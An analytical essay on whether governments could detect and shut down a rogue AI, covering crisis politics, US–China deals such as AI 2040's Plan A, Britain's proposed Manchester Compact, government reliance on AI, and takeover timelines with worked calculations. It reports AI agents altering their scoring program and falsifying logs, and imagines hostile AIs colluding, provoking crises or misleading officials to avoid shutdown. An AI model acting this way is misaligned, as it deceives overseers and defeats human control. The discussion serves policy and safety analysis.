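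AI companies are preparing for a political fight of this kind. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, a report for Axios, Curi (2026) describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it runs exercises on a range of scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

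The planners expect the public to turn on the companies and their leaders, and on President Trump for his reluctance to regulate them. They assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move fast to shut AI down but would struggle because many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on data centre construction, and anyone can already download capable models. The planners also expect Democrats to disagree among themselves. Some Democrats want to ban superintelligence or pause advanced AI, while the proposal for a shutdown switch has bipartisan support.

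A Democratic aide was more hopeful, citing cooperation over COVID and the 2008 financial crisis. Both examples only partly support that view, since the House initially rejected the bank rescue and cooperation over COVID soon faded.

The planning itself could slow a response. Curi reports that it consists mainly of educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that leaders will turn to after a disaster. Those laws might be better informed as a result, or they might protect the companies. The revolt would also be against AI companies in general, and an angry public might demand that they all close while investigators still relied on their models to find the rogue AI.

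Crises can produce agreement between governments as well. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), that a crisis may be the only thing that gets governments to coordinate on AI, because it speeds up decisions and "weaken[s] vetoes". They cite the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

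Those agreements came quickly for diplomacy but slowly compared with a fast takeover. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and one on the safety of nuclear plants eight years after it. A crisis could therefore do more to help the world prevent a second incident than to help it stop the first. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaties, shutdown procedures and private diplomatic channels in advance, because post-crisis agreements work best when they build on existing institutions.

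Weakened vetoes could also suit an AI that needed permission for its plans, so it might have a reason to cause a crisis itself.

### A rogue AI in rival countries

Even a united country could stop only the copies of an AI within its reach. If a rogue AI is running in five countries, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of shutting it down in time, the chance that all five succeed is about 33 per cent. Coordination would raise that chance, because the countries could share evidence and help whichever one was struggling.

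Rival states find it hard to cooperate when they suspect each other. RAND's exercises suggested that American officials might have to rule out a Chinese attack before they could fully commit to working with China.

The usual pessimistic argument is that AI puts countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries are safer if both slow down than if both race, but each gains most by racing while the other slows, so both race. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated way of slowing risky jumps in AI capability. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) raises the prisoner's dilemma as an objection to that call.

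Rival countries have a better chance of cooperating to shut down an AI that both know is rogue. If both act, they get rid of it, but if only one does, that country loses its data centres while the AI survives in the other. Neither gains by leaving the AI running, so each mainly needs to be sure that the other will act, and inspectors or a trusted telephone line could help provide that assurance. The dilemma returns if one government thinks the AI is still on its side. An agreement between rivals also fails to protect people if the AIs have designed it, as with the merger in *AI 2027*.

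China's government seems to take AI emergencies seriously. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the country's national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But shared concern has not yet led to much cooperation. At the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

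### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail how the two countries might overcome this. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast, it recommends a course of action, called Plan A. In its scenario, the two governments use Plan A to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Little of importance happens in the scenario until AI becomes the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election. The new president then proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate AI. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the authors let America make only good choices but tried to make every other country act in its own interest. They think China would accept the proposal because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie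 would suit it.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It has several parts:

- **Declaration and pause.** Each country declares its computing power, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models while negotiations continue, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.
- **New chips.** Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips. Both governments send inspectors to check that these companies supply only licensed customers.
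- **Existing chips.** Most are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through sales records. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of them.
- **Inspection.** The chips go to secure sites that both countries can audit. Sites that only serve customers keep their users' data private, and limits on the connections between chips make them very inefficient for training. Sites that train new models publish their research for anyone to see.
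- **Destruction.** Either country can destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses.

The agreement itself creates a danger, because the world would keep building data centres under it and a race that resumed later would be faster than today's. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that a hundred times more computing power would make AI research ten times faster. His team therefore wants built-in switches that would let either side destroy the new data centres without firing a missile. As a low-technology alternative, the United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them.

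The plan also has a time limit. Alexander notes that the New START nuclear weapons treaty expired in 2026, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country might also use its hidden 1.5 per cent of chips to develop a dangerous AI. The authors calculate that this would take more than a decade, so they want to finish the necessary safety research before then.

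Friedman's main objection is that a shared fear doesn't produce a bargain both sides can accept. China would want access to American research and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can tell each government whether the other is keeping its promises, but they can't give either a reason to keep the deal once the balance of power has changed. Wilkinson and colleagues make the related point that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. Plan A depends on such access.

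Friedman also thinks the scenario gives an American president far too much control over companies, courts and Congress. He thinks about three years is too short to find and monitor nearly all the world's AI chips, when some of the technology needed doesn't exist yet. He warns that data centres designed to be easily destroyed could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

The authors are not very confident either. Friedman reports that they individually put the chance of Plan A at between 3 and 15 per cent, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Kokotajlo raised his estimate for the plan from 15 to 18 per cent after the Hugging Face breach, according to his Lawfare interviewer. Together, these figures imply only about a 2 to 9 per cent chance that a deal happens and stays intact for a decade.

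Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regrets a scenario in which almost nothing serious happens before the deal with China, since strict domestic rules would probably make a deal easier to reach. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising another interview, report that he now wants the United States to regulate first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress. Regulating first seems more realistic, since Congress can pass a law without Beijing's agreement, though Congress would still have to overcome the objection that America was giving up its lead.

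Governments might not need a full agreement to stop a rogue AI. Friedman supports narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic abilities and limited inspections of civilian data centres. Unlike Plan A's register of chips, a hotline would not show officials where an AI was running, but governments could set one up much sooner and keep using it after a larger deal had collapsed.

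### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking a less demanding agreement among a broader group of countries. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker.

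Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and have not been reliably proven to work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

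The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Under the compact, people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be able to be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

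As of early December 2026, governments have not yet agreed to the Compact. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Other governments may be reluctant to go much further. The G20 statement from the innovation ministers' meeting in North Carolina on 2 September called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 decides by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the Compact.

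If Britain succeeds, faster incident reports and independent checks could help governments notice a rogue AI and work out whose it is. The four guardrails would probably do less to get it shut down, because G20 agreements are not legally binding and none of the guardrails commits a government to switch off an AI at another government's request.

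## Governments that rely on AI

The officials who trace attacks, draft shutdown orders and negotiate with other countries could work faster if they used AI. With a good assistant, an analyst might get through a thousand incident reports overnight, and a government lawyer might have a court application ready by morning. But so could the officials who handle a hostile AI's requests. If a planning office uses AI to approve power stations in an afternoon instead of a year, a hostile AI could get one approved just as quickly, and there may no longer be an inspector to question the application.

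### The case for speed

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that if the US government lagged far behind private companies in using AI, it could not respond to the crises AI causes. Companies and AI systems would increasingly take important actions that regulators neither understood nor supervised. With better tools, the government's cybersecurity agency could test for weaknesses continuously, and its standards institute could test new models as fast as companies produced them.

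Vaintrob expects government agencies to fall further behind in using AI. They have few technical staff, slow purchasing rules and old computers, and they get little reward for trying anything new. If progress accelerates, even an agency that stays two years behind will fall further behind in ability, because AI will improve more in those two years.

Waiting would not avoid the dangers of relying on AI either. A government that has not adopted AI gradually will probably rush to adopt it after a crisis, when it has less time for testing and less bargaining power, and the technology is more dangerous. This seems the best part of the argument. Hugging Face's staff faced a small version of this problem when they discovered during an attack that leading commercial models would not help them investigate it. Vaintrob suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts ready to join the government at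 short notice, though they too would need security clearances and access to unfamiliar systems.

AI would speed up some parts of the response much more than others. Detection and attribution involve a lot of reading, which is why Hugging Face could use AI to do days of work in hours. AI would have done less to shorten the 18 days the US government took to get the bank rescue through Congress in 2008. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American laboratories could not use their own tests until the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its rules on 29 February 2020. Faster analysis would have helped them only if it had persuaded officials to relax the rules sooner.

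### How far adoption has gone

The American military has adopted AI quickly since Vaintrob wrote in April 2025. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin (2026), *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, more than two million people used it in a single week (Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million of its users are "power users" (Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Since January 2026, the Pentagon has required its staff to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Enow, *The 30-Day problem*).

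Civilian agencies are moving more slowly. They listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, up 69 per cent from 2024 according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the rise at 105 per cent because it starts from a lower count for 2024. The list includes planned uses, and agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the total, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

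Many public employees have barely started using AI. InnovateUS, which trains them, surveyed people before its courses and found that 51 per cent had never used generative AI (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). Of those non-users, 19 per cent did not know whether they were allowed to use it at work. People who sign up for a course are probably less experienced than their colleagues, so the share of all public employees who have never used generative AI may be lower.

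The government has been slower to hire people who could check the systems. Brookings found that between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026, federal agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Contractors helped develop 72 per cent of the systems in full use for which agencies reported a developer. More than 85 per cent of the "high-impact" systems in use, those that are the main basis for important decisions, lacked some of the required risk information. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, complain that the list includes many plans to hand sensitive functions to AI, with too little transparency.

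These figures suggest that Vaintrob's gap has narrowed in the armed forces, at least in the number of people using AI. But they are weak evidence that the Pentagon could trace a rogue AI. Having many users and few people able to check the systems is also close to the rushed adoption that Vaintrob wanted to avoid.

### Buterin's response to *AI 2027*

A government with good AI might also have much better defences. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the attacking AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He points out that medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in people's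 buildings.

Buterin's main example is the biological attack that kills nearly everyone at the end of the scenario. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, devices that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, they would cut spread by a factor of 18. One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this reduction would bring that to about one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out. Sensors that could recognise unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a weapon to spread undetected. Buterin does not expect these defences to save everyone, but he thinks a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

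He is also optimistic about hacking. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, the attacker will find many flaws, but software developers who have one too can find the flaws before they release their software.

Buterin's proposed defence against persuasion is a personal AI that runs on the user's own devices, is loyal to the user, and warns them when someone is manipulating them. Giving one to everybody would take too long in a fast takeover, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. Many of them already consult several AIs.

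Buterin's arguments hold only if the leading AI does not control every police force and army, cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and does not control what people read so completely that nobody wants defences. He says governments could meet the first condition by choosing local and open-source technology, or fail to meet it by getting lazy and all relying on Palantir, a big American data contractor. He calls his arguments speculative and thinks they are stronger if superintelligence arrives later than the scenario assumes.

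### The authors' replies

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asks who would supply the loyal AI. In the darker ending of AI 2027, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The Chinese company's systems are as untrustworthy as OpenBrain's, and American leaders would not trust an adviser built in China even if they were not. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their other rivals during 2028, so the people Buterin wants to protect would be asking the attacker to protect them. By then, OpenBrain and the government already trust the AI they have and would see little reason to look for another.

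He also doubts that defence alone would be enough. France might protect its power grid from hacking and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building a single dominant AI and hoping it is trustworthy is a dangerous plan, that more time would leave more room for defences, and that real events would probably be messier than the scenario's clean victory. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks being able to tell whether an AI is trustworthy may matter more than being able to build a trustworthy one. An AI planning a takeover would have to keep people from discovering how to tell, and Lifland thinks this could seriously constrain an AI that was only somewhat superhuman.

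Part of the disagreement is about how far behind the defenders could be without losing. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that six months should matter little if a takeover needs several years of building. The record of industrial conversion supports Davidson if a takeover depends on new factories, since even the first converted car plants would take six to ten months to open. It doesn't support him if the AI can win through software and persuasion.

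Kokotajlo's objection about trust is harder to answer. Buterin shows that defenders could do a great deal with a second AI that was nearly as capable as the leading one and really on their side. Governments can make a second AI more likely by buying from several companies, but this doesn't solve the trust problem if no company knows how to make its AI trustworthy.

### The case for friction

If nobody can be sure which AI to trust, people who can refuse to cooperate with an AI become more valuable. The law professor Michael Livermore argued in December 2025, in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, that liberal democracy depends on such people. Bureaucrats raise objections, judges block orders, and administrators demand reasons or quietly delay. Livermore thinks even an elected government should face this resistance, because it protects people from hasty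 or tyrannical decisions.

Livermore distinguishes "algocracy", in which algorithms help human institutions that still argue and push back, from "algoarchy", in which that resistance is gone. One of his test cases is Albania, whose government has announced that, to prevent corruption, an AI will choose the winners of all its supplier contracts, which are worth more than $1 billion a year. He thinks this may be justified, but adds that human discretion over contracts can also help communities build alliances that challenge those in power.

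Livermore mainly worries about an AI that obeys too well. He writes that an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". A rogue AI would disobey, but in both cases a government that had automated its offices would have lost the officials who might have refused to cooperate.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) applies the same reasoning to seizures of power. Would-be dictators have always needed many soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader could seize power with very few supporters. The systems might be openly loyal to that leader, or someone might have trained a hidden loyalty into them.

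A recent case in South Korea shows how much a leader can depend on the cooperation of soldiers and police. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, legislators voted 190 to 0 to end it. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly. Drones under Yoon's control might well have cleared the building before the vote.

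People do not reliably refuse to cooperate with a coup, though. About half of the coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. A conspirator doesn't need everyone's support, and may need only that of the officers near the capital. Human refusal therefore lowers the chance that a coup succeeds, but is far from certain to prevent it.

A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* connects this danger with an AI takeover. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself. If this is right, a president who replaces reluctant officials with AI removes a safeguard against the AI as well as the president.

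### Advice from the system under suspicion

Faster advice could do harm if it came from the AI that officials were investigating. Suppose they ask the government's main model whether a copy of it has gone rogue. An honest model might answer correctly within an hour, but a hostile one could blame China just as quickly. Officials who would otherwise have spent a week investigating might then start moving ships towards the Taiwan Strait that afternoon.

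The OpenAI incident is a partial precedent for this. Rosenbacke cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. (Arnold and Llerena had been unsure whether the agents tried to hide what they did.) An AI could therefore mislead investigators who rely on its own record of its actions, even if they never ask it for advice. Rosenbacke recommends that a separate system always keep the record.

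Consulting several AI models should make officials less likely to be misled, but it helps less if the models tend to fail together. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon began adding ChatGPT and Grok to its platform alongside Google's Gemini. If each of the three independently had a 20 per cent chance of misleading officials in a crisis, the chance that all three would do so would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. However, the researcher Abram Demski notes in his reply to Kokotajlo's post that AI companies train their models with similar methods and data. If the models always failed together, the chance would still be 20 per cent.

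The models might also collude. Lukas Finnveden, another Forethought researcher, thinks several hostile AIs could agree to overthrow people and divide the gains. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't instead make a deal with humans and inform on the rest. Finnveden answers that once the AIs were far more capable than people, officials probably could not work out which informant to believe.

The value of a suspect AI's advice depends largely on whether someone can check it. If the AI reports that a rogue copy is running in a particular building, an engineer can go and look, so the tip is useful whatever its source. But nobody can quickly check a claim that China will attack in March unless America builds more drones. Davidson suggests a test for cases in between. The developer's staff would ask their AI for the 50 most promising ways to protect people, ask human experts for 50 of their own,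 and investigate if the AI had missed a very good one. Kokotajlo expects the result to be too ambiguous to convince leaders who already trust the AI. That seems likely, but the test would give doubters inside the company something specific to argue about.

A government that relies on one AI would also find it harder to shut that AI down. When the White House had Fable 5 withdrawn, users could switch to other models. But withdrawing a model that two million Pentagon workers used every week would interrupt the government's own work, possibly during the emergency, so officials would want stronger evidence before ordering it. Using several suppliers is a fairly easy way to reduce this disruption, though it does less to guarantee honest advice.

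### Vetoes by people who can't judge the advice

A government might try to keep its ability to slow or stop an AI by requiring a person to approve whatever the AI proposes. Livermore thinks "isolated workers in cubicles clicking 'approve'" would have only formal control. Rosenbacke similarly says that people have control if identifiable individuals can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to change the outcome, and if they are held accountable for failing to do so. An official who can approve or reject proposals but cannot tell good ones from bad ones meets only part of this standard.

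Such an official can still cause delay. Suppose an AI sends an office ten proposals every working day, and an official needs two days to check each one properly. In a month of 20 working days, five officials can check 50 of the 200 proposals that arrive, leaving 150 waiting. This queue would slow the AI a great deal if managers accepted it. If they instead told the officials to spend 20 minutes on each proposal, the five could clear a day's proposals in 40 minutes. A human would still sign every proposal, but the AI would have the signature in less than an hour.

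Leaders in an arms race would probably not tolerate waiting for officials to review an AI's proposals. Their impatience would be partly reasonable, because an official who cannot judge the proposals delays good and bad ones alike. In *AI 2027*, people can still refuse Agent-5's recommendations but almost never do.

The American rules on high-impact AI may miss this problem because they apply only when an AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classed as risky in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including machine learning to sort threats at FBI field offices. For more than half, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis. An agency could give the same reason for any system whose advice a person has to approve, even if that person approves everything.

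Officials are also handing some oversight work to AI. In *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, Hale (2026) writes that Pentagon officials have used GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress. Congress relies on such reports to supervise the department. If congressional staff then used AI to summarise them, a report could go from the Pentagon to Congress without anyone reading it closely.

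Rosenbacke wants AI companies to publish how long each new system took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If build times keep falling and review times do not, the company is probably carrying unanswered questions from one system into the next. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, about two months later, even though it had full access to its own systems. The Pentagon's 30-day rule allows half that time, although the developer will usually have done its own tests before release.

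Rosenbacke also wants an outside supervisor with the power to stop a company's work, and a named person responsible for each important decision. The evidence for these measures is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and the co-authors collect 50 older safeguards, such as bank supervisors and football referees, and concede that all of them dealt with something slower than advanced AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the conclusion. But their diagnosis does not depend on whether these measures would work. If control is given away through many small delegations, a veto at the end comes too late to recover much of it.

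Governments could let AI act quickly in some cases and require slow human approval in others. For example, they could let it trigger a circuit breaker that pauses a suspicious system for an hour, but require human approval for decisions that give an AI more power, such as creating a special economic zone. This would preserve much of the benefit of speed, but a hostile AI might use the quick pause against its rivals, and an arms race would put the most pressure on governments to speed up the approvals that ought to be slow.

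One of Rosenbacke's smaller proposals would cause little delay. Every AI agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the access that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The agent could work at full speed until then, and its authority would end if officials did nothing. Rosenbacke cites a rough 2026 survey, run for a company that sells control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work and only a fifth had a procedure for switching off old ones. The expiry date would achieve nothing if an owner renewed a hundred agents at once without checking what they had been doing.

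## How the assumed length of a takeover changes the answer

Whether permits, votes and investigations would hold back an AI takeover depends on how long the takeover lasts. Similarly, a one-month expiry date would interrupt an AI agent whose plan takes a year, but not one whose plan takes a weekend. People on both sides of the dispute tend to assume a length for the takeover without saying which part of the process they are timing.

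### What Bostrom's takeoffs leave time for

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long machines take to go from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

A slow takeoff would leave time for ordinary politics. Governments could try one policy, see it fail and try another. Universities could train experts, and countries that feared an arms race could negotiate a treaty and find ways to enforce it. In a moderate takeoff, Bostrom thinks people would mostly have to rely on institutions that already existed, while governments and companies scrambled for advantage. In a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing until it was too late. A president might have time for a simple action, such as opening the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike, but only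 if someone had planned it beforehand.

A circuit breaker could therefore help even in a fast takeoff, and an order under existing law, like the one that withdrew Fable 5, could help in a moderate one. The value of new laws and treaties is harder to judge because moderate takeoffs vary so much in length. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed, while the convention on the safety of nuclear plants came eight years after Chernobyl. A takeoff of two months and one of three years are both moderate, but only the longer one would give a government time to pass a law, hire inspectors and correct its first mistakes. Many of the forecasts people now argue about fall in this range, so knowing that a takeoff would be moderate doesn't help much in judging whether governments could keep up.

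Writers also use the labels differently. The researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord count a takeoff of several months as fast, so a six-month takeoff is fast in their terms and moderate in Bostrom's.

Bostrom explains the speed of a takeoff with a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into making the AI more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. At first, nearly all the effort comes from people. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the chapter, describes a "crossover", after which most of it comes from the AI. Each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next one, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. This is why Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is less likely than a moderate or fast one. Permits affect the speed of progress only if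 developers need new buildings, such as data centres, to keep improving the AI.

### Three clocks

A takeoff is only one of the things people may be timing when they discuss how long a takeover would take. It helps to separate three clocks:

- **The ability clock** measures how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence.
- **The industrial clock** measures how long AI systems take to become self-sufficient once they are clever enough to direct the work.
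- **The seizure clock** measures the final, open attempt to take power, from the first act that people could recognise as an attack until they can no longer stop it.

In *AI 2027*, the stages of the takeover have very different lengths. AI research takes off over about a year, the robot economy then grows for roughly two more, and the final attack kills most people within hours.

Human institutions also affect each clock differently. Permits mainly slow the industrial clock. A limit on training new models would slow the ability clock, and so might a company's decision to hold a model back for further testing. None of these would do much to lengthen the final attack. At that stage, what matters is how quickly people can get through the response chain.

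The factory argument fails when it treats the time an AI would need to become self-sufficient as the time it would need to seize power. If a chip plant takes three years to build, that is a good reason to doubt that an AI could be self-sufficient in six months, but not that it could seize power in a week. Some people who warn about AI make a similar mistake in the other direction when they conclude that if superintelligence arrives within a year, people will lose control within a year. That would also require the AI to be able to win without its own industry, or people to hand over power willingly.

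Definitions of takeoff mix the time AI takes to become capable with the time it takes to spread through the economy. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that takeoff could end when AI far exceeds people in almost every area, or when it does almost all productive work. If Cowen is right about bottlenecks, these points could be decades apart.

Another definition of takeoff uses economic growth. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander writes that the world economy now doubles about every 25 years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected it to double within four years before it first doubled within one. This would give governments a warning that is hard to miss, since factories, incomes and electricity use would all be growing several times faster than normal. But economic growth roughly measures how fast industry expands. A takeoff inside data centres could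 finish before it had much effect on growth statistics, and officials who waited for a boom would then act too late.

The timelines can also overlap. An AI might try to seize power years before it became self-sufficient, or while other AI systems were still improving quickly.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not forecasts. Suppose an AI openly begins to take over, and people need 3 days to detect it, 7 to attribute the attack, 1 to decide what to do and 14 to carry out the decision:

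3 + 7 + 1 + 14 = 25 days

The first three figures are roughly in line with the Hugging Face breach and the Fable 5 order, while the 14 days are a guess. Now suppose that people have prepared. Every developer checks its records as soon as anyone reports an attack, which cuts attribution to a day. Data centres and network companies have rehearsed a shutdown and know whose orders to follow, so carrying it out takes two days:

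3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7 days

| Length of the open takeover | Unprepared response (25 days) | Prepared response (7 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 23 days too late | 5 days too late |
| 14 days | 11 days too late | 7 days to spare |
| 60 days | 35 days to spare | 53 days to spare |

In this example, preparation decides whether people finish responding in time only if the takeover lasts between 7 and 25 days. People have time to stop a 60-day takeover even without preparation, though they would suffer more damage before they stopped it. They can stop a two-day takeover only if someone notices the AI before it attacks. The prepared response takes four days after detection, so someone would have to notice at least two days before the attack began, or at least 20 days before without preparation.

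Preparation saves time only on attribution and carrying out the order, because the decision already takes just one day. If officials needed a new law and took as long as Congress did in 2008, the decision would take 18 days. The prepared response would then take 24 days, almost as long as the unprepared one, and would finish after the 14-day takeover.

A takeover that depends on an industrial build-up takes much longer. If the physical work takes 12 months and the permits take another 24, the total is 36 months. A government that waived 90 per cent of the permit time would cut the total to 14.4 months.

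The AI might also speed up the work itself. If it could do so fivefold, as *AI 2027* guesses for the conversion to robots, the 12 months would become 2.4:

| | All permits required | 90 per cent of permit time waived |
|---|---|---|
| Work at ordinary speed | 36 months | 14.4 months |
| Work five times as fast | 26.4 months | 4.8 months |

The waiver alone saves 21.6 months, compared with 9.6 months for the faster work. With these figures, an AI would gain more from one friendly government than from a fivefold improvement in engineering, though it would need both to finish in under five months.

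Every total in this second table is far longer than 25 days, so during a build-up the speed of a response matters less than whether anyone starts one. A committee that needed six months to act could still stop the 14.4-month build-up if it started by the eighth month. But it would need a reason to start, and a robot factory that creates jobs and supplies the army doesn't look like an emergency.

These calculations leave out many things, most importantly whether the response would work. An order that operators carry out on day seven does little good if the AI has copies abroad or the data centre keeps running on its own generators. If a timely response succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, even a prepared country would fail to stop three out of five 14-day takeovers.

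The calculations also assume fixed lengths, though each side would react to the other. An AI that noticed investigators closing in might attack early or disable the networks they were using. Officials could isolate suspect systems before they finished attributing the attack. Permits and building work can also overlap. If they overlapped completely, the original build-up would take 24 months instead of 36, and the waiver would cut it to 12, saving a year instead of nearly two.

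### How soon AI could do without people

Forecasters disagree most about how long AIs would need to become industrially self-sufficient. In their April 2025 interview, Kokotajlo estimated that superintelligences with the president's support would need about a year. Given the same assumptions and a start in early 2028, Patel guessed "maybe 2040", after saying he would need to work through the numbers. Kokotajlo described the disagreement as his one year versus Patel's ten, though Patel's answer was closer to 12.

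Neither expected superintelligences to design everything correctly on the first attempt. Kokotajlo said they would learn by building things, as people do, in many factories and laboratories at once. His main claim was that learning from practice is a skill. Some people need fewer attempts than others, and a superintelligence should need fewer than the best of them.

He compared this with sending a group of modern people back to the Roman Empire to start an industrial revolution. They would know roughly what to aim for but lack much of the practical skill. It actually took almost 2,000 years, and Kokotajlo wondered whether the group could do it in 200, or even 20. Patel thought that knowing how history had turned out would help more than superintelligence would, which makes the comparison too generous to the AI. The group would already know that steam engines and railways work, but an AI inventing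 something new would not know in advance that it would work.

Alexander argued that a superintelligence could speed up work more than Elon Musk does at SpaceX. Musk presses engineers about individual parts, but his time is limited. If a rocket's supply chain has 10,000 parts, a superintelligence could assign a copy of itself to each one. Patel replied that even with some of the most capable people in the world, SpaceX had needed two decades of experiments that failed in unexpected ways. Alexander also mentioned China's rapid development since the late 1970s, but Patel pointed out that China could copy technology from richer countries.

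Patel's objections are stronger against new inventions than against robots. Kokotajlo asked him to treat the two separately, because the takeover in *AI 2027* requires only a self-sufficient robot economy, and microscopic machines could come much later without changing the plot. Humanoid robots and car factories already exist. To become self-sufficient, an AI could copy what people do now, much as China did.

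The estimates of robot output suggest that one year is too short, but they don't support 12 years either if a superintelligence is in charge. To be self-sufficient, the AI would also have to make advanced chips without people, and a new chip plant currently takes about three years to reach volume production. A few years therefore seems more plausible than one year or 12, provided that governments help and the AI can buy or take over existing chip plants. Without such help, it could take much longer.

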